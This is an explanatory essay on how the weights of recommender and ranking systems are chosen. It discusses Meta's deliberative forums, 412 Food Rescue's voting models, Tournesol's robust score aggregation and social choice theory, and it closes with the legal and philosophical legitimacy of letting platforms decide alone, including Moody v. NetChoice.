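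BIT reports that informing users was the top choice in all three assemblies. Participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower, because they thought it would reduce discussion of climate change. In another article, BIT says the assemblies agreed on action "to curb the spread" of such content, which is hard to reconcile with the more detailed account of the vote.

If the detailed account is right, the participants in effect advised Meta to set the ranking penalty on these posts to zero. But they chose between kinds of action and never compared a small penalty with a large one. BIT also acknowledges that it did not tell them how well each option was likely to work. They may have preferred labels because they believed labels change people's minds, and nobody gave them evidence on whether they do.

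Meta told BIT that it was using the lessons in several ongoing efforts, including a tool for attaching trusted climate information to comments. This fits the assemblies' first choice, though Meta may have already planned some of the work. BIT published what the groups had decided, but the journalist Casey Newton reported that Facebook would not tell him the outcome, according to 9to5Mac.

Outside Meta, researchers describe little that resembles a panel with power over a feed. Stray and colleagues drew on a large BBC study of users' values for their own list, but asking users what they value does not give them the power to decide. Stray and colleagues also list processes for resolving tradeoffs among the people affected as an open problem. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) write that users rarely take part in designing recommenders or the tests that validate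 them. A public broadcaster or smaller platform may have let a panel set its live weights, but no such case is well known. The lung transplant committee deliberates about a ranking system that is in use, but most of its members are professionals.

### How a panel could decide a tradeoff

In 2021 the researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed a larger role for panels under the name platform democracy. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* objects that chief executives decide on the speech of billions of people under pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments, and argues that democratic processes could instead give a company a "people's mandate" for its policies. Equality by Lot (2022), a blog about choosing decision makers by lottery, describes the paper as a case for using such lotteries to govern social networks. Ranking was one of the motives, and in a talk abstract Ovadya (2022)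 mentions letting people determine for themselves whether ranking systems should help bridge social divides.

Ekstrand and colleagues describe how a company's designers build a recommender. They identify an opportunity, evaluate ideas on existing data, sometimes show an early version to a few users, and then run live tests. Users only evaluate what designers have already conceived, usually through their clicks and without knowing it. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and others affected to become full co-designers. They draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labor movements as a way to give workers influence over the technology they used. On this view, a panel that only chooses among finished rankings is consulted too late, because the designers have already decided what to measure.

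A panel could therefore meet twice. At the first meeting, members would learn how the feed works and decide which benefits and harms engineers should measure. Engineers would then test several versions of the feed on live traffic. At the second meeting, members would compare unlabeled sample feeds from each version, study the measured effects and set limits.

Suppose the question is how strongly to push down posts that start hostile arguments. The engineers test four penalties and get these invented results:

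| Version | Hostile posts per 100 shown | Political posts per 100 shown | Comments per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Small | 9 | 14 | 9.7 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Large | 3 | 6 | 7.6 |

Going from no penalty to a small one reduces comments by 0.1 for each hostile post avoided. The next step reduces them by 0.2 for each hostile post avoided, and the last reduces them by 0.5 and also halves the number of political posts. After seeing this, the panel might decide that a feed should contain at most 7 hostile posts and at least 10 political posts per 100. Only the medium penalty meets both limits. If members disagree about the limits, they will also need a voting rule.

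The engineers would then find a penalty that satisfies the limits and keep it up to date, much as YouTube's program does for its minimum levels. The panel could require them to bring the question back to it if avoiding one more hostile post ever means losing more than half a comment.

The panel should also choose a default. Participants in Meta's forums often favored user control, and a panel might be tempted to resolve every hard tradeoff by leaving it to users.

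### The case for panels

A panel can include people who would never open a settings menu, answer a transplant network's survey or propose a change to X's code. The Meta forums did this imperfectly, but inviting a sample still reaches a wider group than waiting for volunteers. But a random sample of users can miss small groups with a lot at stake. It might include very few creators or people whom posts are about, both of whom Ekstrand and colleagues count among those affected. These groups could testify before the panel or have reserved seats, though reserved seats would make the panel less representative of users.

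Participants also learn. On nine factual questions in the 2022 forum, the share of correct answers rose by about ten percentage points. In 2023, Germans, Spaniards and Americans gained between 15.6 and 20.5 points on a question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. But after the weekend, fewer than half the participants in every country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work. In Brazil the share fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%. This limited understanding is a good reason to ask panels which results they will accept, and to leave the weights to engineers.

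Members can also explain their decision, and others can dispute the explanation. The climate assemblies opposed lower ranking because they thought it would reduce discussion, and Meta could test that by experiment. X mostly published its weights without reasons that critics could examine.

### Objections and replies

A company that picks the question can keep its most valuable tradeoffs off the agenda. Meta looks for topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product," which could exclude the weight on comments in Facebook's feed. None of its forums has considered how much engagement Facebook should give up for other values. An independent body could choose the questions, or participants could add their own. The 2025 forum on AI agents was a small step in this direction. Six companies took part, and outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing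 materials, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. But a forum that companies organize for their own use still depends on whether they want the answer.

The sponsor might also influence opinions through the event itself. In all ten national samples that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1.1 to 11.8 points. Better information could explain this, but so could a weekend of hearing about useful applications. Participants did not always move toward giving companies more freedom, however. In the forum on wearables, American opposition to AI glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Only 24% of the Americans wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public.

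Another objection is that Meta can ignore the result. In 2022, however, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. In the climate pilot, users' support for more such assemblies depended on Meta acting on what they said. *Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder, 2023) proposes a system of councils with powers resembling those of legislatures and courts. A more modest remedy is for the company to promise in advance to adopt whichever of its proposed options the panel chooses. That would make the vote binding, but it would also encourage the company to propose only options it finds acceptable, so someone else would need a say in which options are included.

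People in different countries disagree, and deliberation does not always narrow the gap. After deliberating, 65% of Brazilian participants but only 32% of Germans supported using online activity to personalize chatbots. On humanlike chatbots, the gap between the most and least supportive countries grew from 10 points to 14. Separate national panels could set different limits, since a feed doesn't have to work the same way everywhere. But a national majority might choose limits that silence a minority. Participants in 2023 seemed aware of this risk. Between 61% and 70% in each country wanted chatbots to draw on perspectives from the user's national organizations unless these conflicted with human rights or marginalized some groups. Without that condition, support was between 30% and 44%. A platform could likewise let national panels choose within common limits that protect minorities.

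Finally, panels are slow. Stanford published its report on the October 2023 forum in April 2024, while a platform like X may change a weight every few weeks. No panel could approve every change, but a limit on hostile posts can stay in place while the weights change. Meta makes a similar argument for asking panels about basic principles, which it can apply to many later decisions. Principles are harder to check than limits, though, because a company can claim that almost any design respects "transparency."

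A limit can also stay in force after the opinions behind it have changed. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of a new sample in 2025. A panel's limits should therefore expire, so that the company must ask again.

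## Voting on priorities at 412 Food Rescue and Tournesol

When the members of a panel still disagree after discussion, a social choice rule can combine their judgments by a fixed procedure, such as counting points. Two nonprofit projects have built rankers around such rules. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue worked with researchers on a ranker that gave donors, drivers, recipients and staff a vote on where surplus food should go. Tournesol, the video recommender, uses volunteers' comparisons to score each video on several criteria, and viewers choose how much each criterion counts.

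### Training a model to vote

When a grocery store or caterer has food to give away, a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue chooses an organization to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher placed more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often made the convenient choice, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this can leave out the places that need food most. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which the people involved decided how to balance efficiency against equity.

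They could not hold an election for every donation. The researchers instead trained a model of each person's judgments and let the models rank the recipients. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers, calls this approach virtual democracy. The charity emailed its contacts to find volunteers for the study, and 24 people took part. Two of them, a couple, shared a model, which made 23 models. The training had three stages:

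1. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed in travel time, number of clients, how recently and how often they had received food, and the poverty, income and access to food in their clients' neighborhoods. Thirteen people later answered 50 to 100 more.
2. Fifteen people also wrote an explicit rule, giving points to each factor.
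3. These fifteen saw both of their models without labels, along with the cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better.

The model in the first stage is a weighted sum with some randomness added. If x and y list the two organizations' factors and β lists the person's weights, then

P(choose x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. Suppose someone's weights are 2 on poverty and −3 on travel time, with each factor scaled from 0 to 1. A pantry with a poverty rating of 0.9 and a travel rating of 0.5 scores 0.3, and one with ratings of 0.2 and 0.3 scores −0.5. Under the model, this person has a 79% chance of choosing the first pantry. Training finds the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

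On 50 new questions, the trained models predicted an average of 83% of answers, and the explicit rules predicted 78%. Ten of the fifteen people chose their trained model. One employee of a recipient organization preferred a rule that was right 76% of the time to a trained model that was right 90% of the time, because the employee thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case reactions.

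The two methods also drew out different priorities, so the choice of method can affect the weights before anyone counts votes. One of the charity's employees thought about daily logistics when comparing pairs and gave travel time a high weight, but wrote a rule that favored poor neighborhoods. The employee chose the trained model, judging it closer to what mattered in practice.

### Counting the votes

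For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most points across all the models comes first.

All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the shares participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's share equally among its models.

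| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave the most weight to staff because they run the service and know every part of it. Everyone, including donors, gave donors the least because they have no role after the food leaves. As a result, one staff member's model had more than eight times the influence of a donor's.

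Suppose three pantries could take a delivery, and the models within each group agree. Pantry A is close to the donor, B is farther away in a poorer area, and C is in a poor area at the edge of the city.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | B, C, A | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | A, B, C | 38 | 19 | 0 |
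| Donors | 11 | B, C, A | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | 130 | 135 | 35 |

B wins, although groups with 65 of the 100 votes put A first. Borda favors B because nobody ranks it last. But if C is closed that afternoon, A beats B by 65 points to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C had no chance of winning.

The researchers accepted this weakness partly because Borda tolerates errors in the predicted votes. Procaccia explains the theorem informally in his lecture, saying that if the true Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse them. The theorem assumes a particular kind of random error, scattered around each person's true ranking. It does not cover cases where all the models make the same mistake, for example because the questions left out a factor that everyone cares about.

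Five participants discussed the Borda count in a workshop, and others heard about it in interviews. They generally liked that every organization got a score, and several called the method democratic. But three people had trouble thinking of any alternative, so their approval is weak evidence about Borda in particular.

### Results against the dispatchers' decisions

Lee and colleagues tested the ranker on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. They compared its top-ranked recipients with the ones dispatchers had chosen and with ones a program picked at random.

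| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 | – |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% | – |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |

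The voting models did better than the dispatchers on both equity and distance. If the simulation is right, the charity had not reached the Pareto front for these measures, so much of the improvement did not require trading the interests of drivers against those of hungry people. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the old inequality to dispatchers' tendency to think of organizations they had served recently.

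The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dispatchers. The simulation checked opening hours and the types of food an organization accepts, but a real pantry may not answer the phone or may have a full refrigerator. The comparison also doesn't show that the vote caused the improvement. The researchers did not test a formula written by one employee, which might also have spread donations more evenly if it kept track of who had received food.

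The staff had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some weighted need as heavily as travel time. Staff members also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favor large or medium-sized organizations. All participants said taking part increased their trust in the ranker and the charity, though one volunteer later lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

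The people who eat the donated food had no vote. Employees of the recipient organizations represented them because, Lee and colleagues explain, they rarely know how donations reach them and the charity had no contact details for them. Of the 24 participants, 23 were white, and all 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least some college education.

### What dispatchers use now

By 2019 the researchers had connected the ranker to the charity's records and let participants try it on a laptop, but putting it into daily use was still the next step. Dispatchers later received a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of work with Lee and is part of the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. The tool removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then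 moves up those that are near the donor or haven't received anything for a while. The description doesn't mention personal models or votes.

The two factors that move an organization up the ranking are the ones the staff's models weighted most heavily. Donors, recipients and volunteers tended to spread their weights more evenly across all the factors, including poverty, income and food access, except for the organization's size. Food Rescue Hero says the tool leaves out food insecurity data because some areas don't have them, so including them would make the tool work less well for some partner charities. This reason is practical and doesn't reject the vote, but the result is close to what the staff alone would have chosen.

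The dispatcher still makes the final decision, as nearly all the participants in 2019 had wanted. Writing for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that organizations in the bottom quarter for deliveries have doubled their number of deliveries since the feature launched. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because organizations at the bottom in one period tend to rise in the next anyway, since some were there by chance or had only just joined.

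### Scoring videos on Tournesol

Tournesol's voters judge the videos themselves. A contributor watches two videos and says which is better on criteria such as "reliable and not misleading" or "clear and pedagogical," according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. A program then turns the comparisons into scores. Tournesol has used a generalized version of the Bradley–Terry model, which in its basic form is

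P(prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₐ − θ_b)))

Here θₐ and θ_b are the scores that one contributor's answers imply for the two videos. If the first video's score is higher by 1, the contributor has a 73% chance of preferring it, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

The next step combines the contributors' scores into a global score for each video. *Tournesol* (2021), the project's white paper, describes an early version that computes personal and global scores together. It balances three aims: personal scores should fit each contributor's comparisons, they should not differ from the global scores without reason, and global scores should not become large without support.

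The method for combining scores matters because a public website attracts people who want to promote their own videos. Suppose five contributors give a video 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100. The mean is 22.4, far above the scores that four of the five gave, while the median is 3. If the fifth person raises the 100 to 1,000, the mean rises to 202.4 but the median stays at 3.

A simplified formula shows how a program can also limit the influence of a lone voter. For one video, it chooses the global score ρ that minimizes

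Σ wₙ |θₙ − ρ| + νρ²

Here θₙ is contributor n's score and wₙ is that contributor's voting weight. The first term alone would give the weighted median. The second pulls the result toward zero, and ν sets how strongly. Let ν be 0.25 and every voting weight be 1. If only one contributor scores the video, ρ is 2 whether the score is 100 or a million. Each additional score of 100 can raise ρ by at most 2. With the five scores above, ρ is 3, the same as the median, because enough contributors support that value to outweigh the pull toward zero.

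Someone who creates enough fake accounts can still manipulate a median. If four honest people give scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, one fake score of 100 leaves the median at 3, and three raise it only to 4, but a fourth raises it to 52. Tournesol therefore assigns voting rights partly by email domain. An address from an organization that checks who its members are counts for more than one that anyone can create quickly, and trusted contributors can pass on some of their trust by vouching for others. VentureBeat reports that contributors also can't see other people's votes while they compare videos, so they can't simply copy the majority.

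Robust rules can limit the influence of well-informed people as well as manipulators. Suppose the fifth contributor is a pharmacist who gives a video −100 for reliability because it recommends a dangerous dose. Under the median, that rating has no more influence than the same rating from a troll. A program can't distinguish a manipulator from the one person who knows something important by using the ratings alone. It needs other evidence about who deserves trust. Relying on email domains for that evidence may favor people at universities and companies over equally sensible people who have only a free account.

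Contributors also differ in how they use the scale. For someone who has compared only excellent lectures, an average score means a very good video. Before combining contributors' scores, Tournesol's software adjusts them to a common scale, using the videos that several people have judged.

The vote determines each video's score on each criterion, and viewers then set their own weights on the criteria. Suppose a lecture has global scores of 60 for reliability and 20 for clarity, and a short explainer has 30 and 70. A viewer who counts both equally sees the explainer first, by 100 to 80. One who counts reliability twice sees the lecture first, by 140 to 130. This division of labor is sensible because other people's judgment helps in deciding whether a video misleads, while how much clarity matters on a given evening is mostly the viewer's business, as the argument from self-rule holds.

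### Averaging people's weights

When everyone must share one set of weights, as with hearts for transplant, it seems natural to average them. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a well-known argument for this in 1955. Suppose that each person has consistent preferences among risky prospects, in the sense of expected utility theory, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

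U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

On Harsanyi's assumptions, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the group's utility should be one too. The group's weight on each objective is the sum of the members' weights on it, each multiplied by that member's a.

The theorem does not determine how large each a should be, and people's choices can't reveal it. Someone with weights of 0.74 and 0.26 answers every question the same way as someone with weights of 1.48 and 0.52. Somebody has to pick a scale for each person before averaging, and the usual scales can give different results.

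Suppose two people each have weights of (0.74, 0.26) and a third has (0, 1). The first method scales each person's weights to add up to 1, which these already do. The second scales them so that their squares add up to 1. For the first two people, this means dividing by √(0.74² + 0.26²) = 0.784, which gives (0.943, 0.331). The third person's weights stay at (0, 1) because their squares already add up to 1.

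| Scale | Average weight on objective 1 | Average weight on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| Arrows have length 1 | 0.629 | 0.554 |

Switching from the first scale to the second moves the lead from the second objective to the first. Both methods preserve each of the three people's rankings, but the second method gives each of the first two people 1.27 times as much influence relative to the third. In this example, any factor above 1.04 reverses the order.

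The first method gives everyone the same number of points to distribute. The second gives more points to people who divide their concern among several objectives. With six objectives, as in the heart study, someone who cares equally about all of them gets 2.4 times as many points as someone who cares about only one. Zilberstein and colleagues used both scales at different stages of their algorithm, which is harmless when only one person's weights are involved. When they averaged weights across people, they used the first scale, on which each person's weights add up to 1.

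Taking the median of the weights can ignore a minority. In the example, the median weight on the first objective is 0.74, which is exactly what the two people who agree want, and the third person's choice has no effect. With more objectives, taking a separate median for each can give every objective a weight of zero, as it does if three people each put all their weight on a different one of three objectives.

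In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's conclusion. He argued that a weighted sum gives the same score to handing a good to one of two equally deserving people for certain and to tossing a coin for it, as long as the total expected utility is the same. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. 412 Food Rescue partly addressed this, because its models could include how long an organization had waited. Most of them did, so a pantry that missed out one week would move up the next.

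### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, sometimes gives people the impression that no voting system can be fair. The actual claim is narrower. It concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
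- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count meets the first and third conditions but breaks the second, as the example of pantry C shows. This is tolerable at a food charity, since nobody closes a pantry to influence a vote. It would be more serious if someone with a stake in the outcome could add options. A company could help a favored item by adding slightly worse copies of it. Voters who prefer the item to its main rival would rank the copies between the two, which would widen the item's lead on their ballots, while voters who prefer the rival would rank the copies below both, which would leave the gap unchanged.

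One way around Arrow's theorem is to average people's weights, which, unlike rankings, reflect how strongly each person cares about each objective. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns unless the rule can also compare that strength between people. The choice of scale for the weights matters so much because it makes this comparison.

Majority votes between pairs of posts can also be consistent when people's preferences have a common structure. For example, if an odd number of people each rank posts by a weighted sum of the same two objectives, they can be ordered by how much weight they put on the first objective. Unless one post dominates the other, there is a cutoff in this order where people switch from preferring one post to preferring the other. The middle person is always on the larger side of the cutoff, so majority votes always agree with that person's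 ranking and never contradict each other.

With three objectives, this guarantee disappears. Suppose three options have these scores:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three people each care about a different objective. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another. Averaging the weights gives each option 2 points, a tie that is at least consistent and arguably the right answer.

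### Learning one set of weights from everyone's answers

Each of 412 Food Rescue's models had its own weights, and the Borda count combined their rankings again for every donation. A public body might prefer a single list of weights that people can read and criticize, like the one used to allocate lungs. The group's ranking must then be one that some weighted sum could produce. Ge and colleagues, including Procaccia, named this problem linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Their main application is training language models on people's choices between answers.

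The standard approach pools everyone's comparisons and finds the weights that fit them best, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Ge and colleagues proved that this method and a broad class of similar ones can rank b above a even when everyone prefers a to b. Even if each person's answers fit a weighted sum perfectly, there may be no single set of weights that fits all the pooled answers. The best-fitting weights then get some pairs wrong, which can include a pair on which everyone agrees.

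Averaging people's weights avoids this problem. If option a scores higher than option b under each person's weights, it also scores higher under their average, whatever scale each person uses. So it makes sense to learn a separate model for each person before combining them, as Lee and colleagues did, even though each person has to answer more questions.

Pooled fitting has a second fault. Even when some set of weights agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the method can choose different weights. Ge and colleagues built a rule that avoids both problems. Their rule is based on the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each option beats in a majority vote, but it considers only weighted sums that respect unanimous preferences. Their results concern consistency with people's rankings, so they don't show that the majority has chosen good weights.

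### Letting objectives vote

Some researchers have proposed having AI agents vote on behalf of different objectives or interests. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, outline a travel recommender with separate agents for travelers, for businesses such as hotels, and for third parties such as local residents. Each agent ranks the destinations by its own objective, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, propose the same approach for job listings, with agents for candidates, companies and regulators. Nobody has yet tested either design as a whole.

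Rankings have the advantage of being unitless, so this approach gives the same result whether a program measures watch time in seconds or minutes. But a ranking also discards how far apart the options are. The three posts from the first section have scores for engagement and informativeness of (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9). An engagement agent and an informativeness agent would rank them in opposite orders, and all three would tie under Borda. They would still tie if the middle post scored 0.89 on both objectives and was clearly the best choice, or 0.11 on both and was clearly a poor one.

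The choice of voting rule also affects the result. In the example of the three pantries, Borda picks B, but Copeland picks A because it beats each of the others in a majority vote. *Fair Agents* cites evidence that different rules give "vastly different outcomes" and describes a plan to compare several. The paper on job listings adds that majority-based rules favor matches that win most head-to-head votes, while Borda tends to give niche objectives a better chance.

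The number of agents also acts as a hidden set of weights. With three agents, third parties have one vote in three. *Fair Agents* allows designers to split an agent, for instance by replacing the third-party agent with one for residents and one for the environment. Third parties would then have two votes in four, and if the two agents usually agreed, residents and the environment would gain a good deal of power from what looks like a technical decision. This may be a good method for combining objectives, but no person votes at any point, and the designers remain in charge.

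### Whether a vote is neutral

People who defend voting on weights often call it neutral because the organizer only counts, which is nearly true when there are two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. With three or more options, no method is uniquely fair in this way, and someone has to choose among several reasonable ones.

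At 412 Food Rescue, several choices came before the choice of rule. The charity's contact list determined who could volunteer, and the researchers decided that clients would not take part. They also chose the factors, keeping those that participants had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organization in case these prompted biased answers. That was probably wise, but it meant that nobody could vote to give priority to homeless shelters. The share of votes assigned to each group gave three employees almost half the total.

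A defender can answer that every procedure needs choices of this kind, and that when designers set the weights themselves, the same few people make all the choices. The participants also made some of the choices here, since they proposed the group shares and picked which model would represent them. And someone who sets up a vote usually can't predict which pantry will benefit from the Borda count in the thousands of decisions that follow, so they have little opportunity to favor anyone through the choice of rule. Lee and colleagues argue similarly that voters can gain little from lying, because the same model will rank recipients in many situations they can't foresee.

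The reply defends the voting rule more convincingly than the choice of voters. Nobody can foresee how Borda will treat pantry B next March, but a vote without clients will predictably give less weight to what only clients know, such as which pantries treat people badly. A voter may also know which weights will serve their interests for years. The manager of a large pantry, for example, knows that a high weight on size will keep helping it, though with 3 votes in 100 the manager can't do much alone.

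Organizers can test how much the voting rule and the choice of voters affect the results. The researchers had the 23 models and the records of 1,760 donations, so they could have repeated the count with equal votes for every person, with a majority-based rule, or without the staff. If the leading recipients had hardly changed, the arguments about procedure would have mattered little in practice. If they had changed often, the participants could have looked at the differences and chosen among the rules themselves, with more information than they had in the workshop, which showed them only one rule.

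## What makes a choice of weights legitimate

Suppose 412 Food Rescue had put its voting models into daily use, and a volunteer thought they had picked the wrong pantry. The volunteer might still accept the choice as legitimate and make the delivery, because donors, drivers, pantries and staff had all helped set up the method. Facebook probably improved its feed when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, but the change lacked this legitimacy because users had no say in it and the public learned the details from leaked documents.

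A choice of weights is legitimate if the people who have to live with it have good reason to accept it, including those who would have chosen differently. This is different from being correct, which means striking the best balance between the objectives. The philosopher David Estlund uses this distinction to argue against rule by experts, since an expert may well be right, but that alone doesn't give the expert authority over others. Iason Gabriel made a similar argument about AI in 2020. Because people hold very different moral beliefs, designers should, in Gabriel's view, look for principles that people could endorse as fair despite those differences, rather than for the one true morality.

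In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) extends this reasoning to the companies that run feeds, search engines and chatbots. He asks what people with power over others use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it. A good ranking settles only the first question. If one person decides what everyone sees, and the others can neither influence the decision nor hold that person to account, they are not that person's equals, even if the feed is excellent. Lazar adds that when a community authorizes its decision makers and they follow proper procedures, its members partly indemnify them against mistakes. Facebook's users had authorized nobody, so on this view they had a stronger complaint about a bad weight than citizens have about an honest error by a public body.

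### Four standards

These ideas suggest four standards for a choice of weights:

- **A say.** The people affected can influence the choice, either directly or through someone they can replace.
- **Public reasons.** The choosers explain the choice on grounds that people with different values could accept.
- **Contest and revision.** People can challenge the choice, and a successful challenge changes it.
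- **Competence.** The choosers know enough to foresee roughly what the weights will do.

The first three conditions draw on Lazar's list of what governing well requires: authorship, transparency, consistency, accountability and the possibility of resistance. The fourth, competence, is not on his list, but without it the other three can produce weights that hurt the people they were meant to protect. In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed similar conditions for health insurers that ration treatment. Insurers would have to give public, relevant reasons and allow appeals, but would not have to give patients a vote.

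Public reasons matter more for rankers than for laws. A law mostly works by getting people to follow it, so lawmakers have to publish it. Lazar calls this an accidental virtue, a moral benefit that is a side effect of how a technology works. A ranker works just as well on people who know nothing about its weights, so its owners have to choose deliberately to be open. A legislature can also decline to say which of two lawful opinions deserves more attention, but a ranker has to put one of them first.

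The standards conflict. For example, the workshop behind Stray and colleagues' list of values was competent but gave users little say. Its participants knew a lot about recommender systems but could hardly speak for the billions of people who use them.

A vote gives people a say but can make the reasons for the result harder to state. If pantry B wins a Borda count, the organizers can say that it got the most points, but they may be unable to say why it was the best choice, because one voter ranked it highly for its poverty rate and another for its location.

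A right to contest every decision is also impractical on a large platform. R Street's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a think tank paper that opposes most such regulation, gives the example of a platform that moderates 350 million uploads a day with 99.9% accuracy. The platform would still make about 350,000 mistakes a day, and reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts, even if nobody appealed a correct decision. People can realistically contest the weights and floors, but not each post's position in each feed.

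### The argument for designer fiat

Designer fiat is the usual arrangement, and there is a reasonable argument for it:

1. The owners of a ranker have the right to exercise editorial judgment over it.
2. Users who dislike the result can leave.
3. The people who build the ranker know best how it works.
4. Someone has to answer for the results, and the owners can.
5. So the owners' choice of weights is legitimate without a binding say for anyone else.

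For example, we accept that a chef chooses the menu without a vote because diners can eat elsewhere, the chef knows how to cook, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad meal.

### Editorial judgment and *Moody v. NetChoice*

In the United States, the main legal support for the first premise is the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate content. The Texas law barred them from removing a post, or making it less visible, because of its viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared a feed to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade whose organizers decide who marches. The First Amendment protects the expressive choices Facebook and YouTube make when they apply their content standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. A state may not override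 those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views.

The Supreme Court left several questions open. It struck down neither law, and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. Both laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too great a burden, while another thought the platforms could expand their existing complaint process. The Supreme Court did not resolve that disagreement. Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online." Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether owners still make a protected choice if they use an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the definition of "hateful" to the tool.

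Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. McBrien (2024) argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that it clearly covers only the enforcement of a platform's content guidelines. Goldman (2024) calls the majority opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online," but expects years of further litigation. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that the Florida case is going to trial.

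A California law has since raised the question that Kagan set aside. It bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and defines these as feeds that select other users' posts using information about the viewer. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that some personalized feeds may be expressive, but that courts need the facts about each one. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own challenges. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the restrictions while the case continues. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. Davila reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. The platforms appealed,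 and California filed its reply in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that judging what an audience wants is a large part of what editors do. In a weighted sum, Davila's description fits the predicted probabilities, which a model learns from behavior, but not the weights, which reflect somebody's judgment. Two companies could make identical predictions about a person and still show that person different feeds if one counted a reply 27 times as much as a like and the other counted them equally. It is harder to say whether the choice of weights also conveys a message, as the First Amendment may require.

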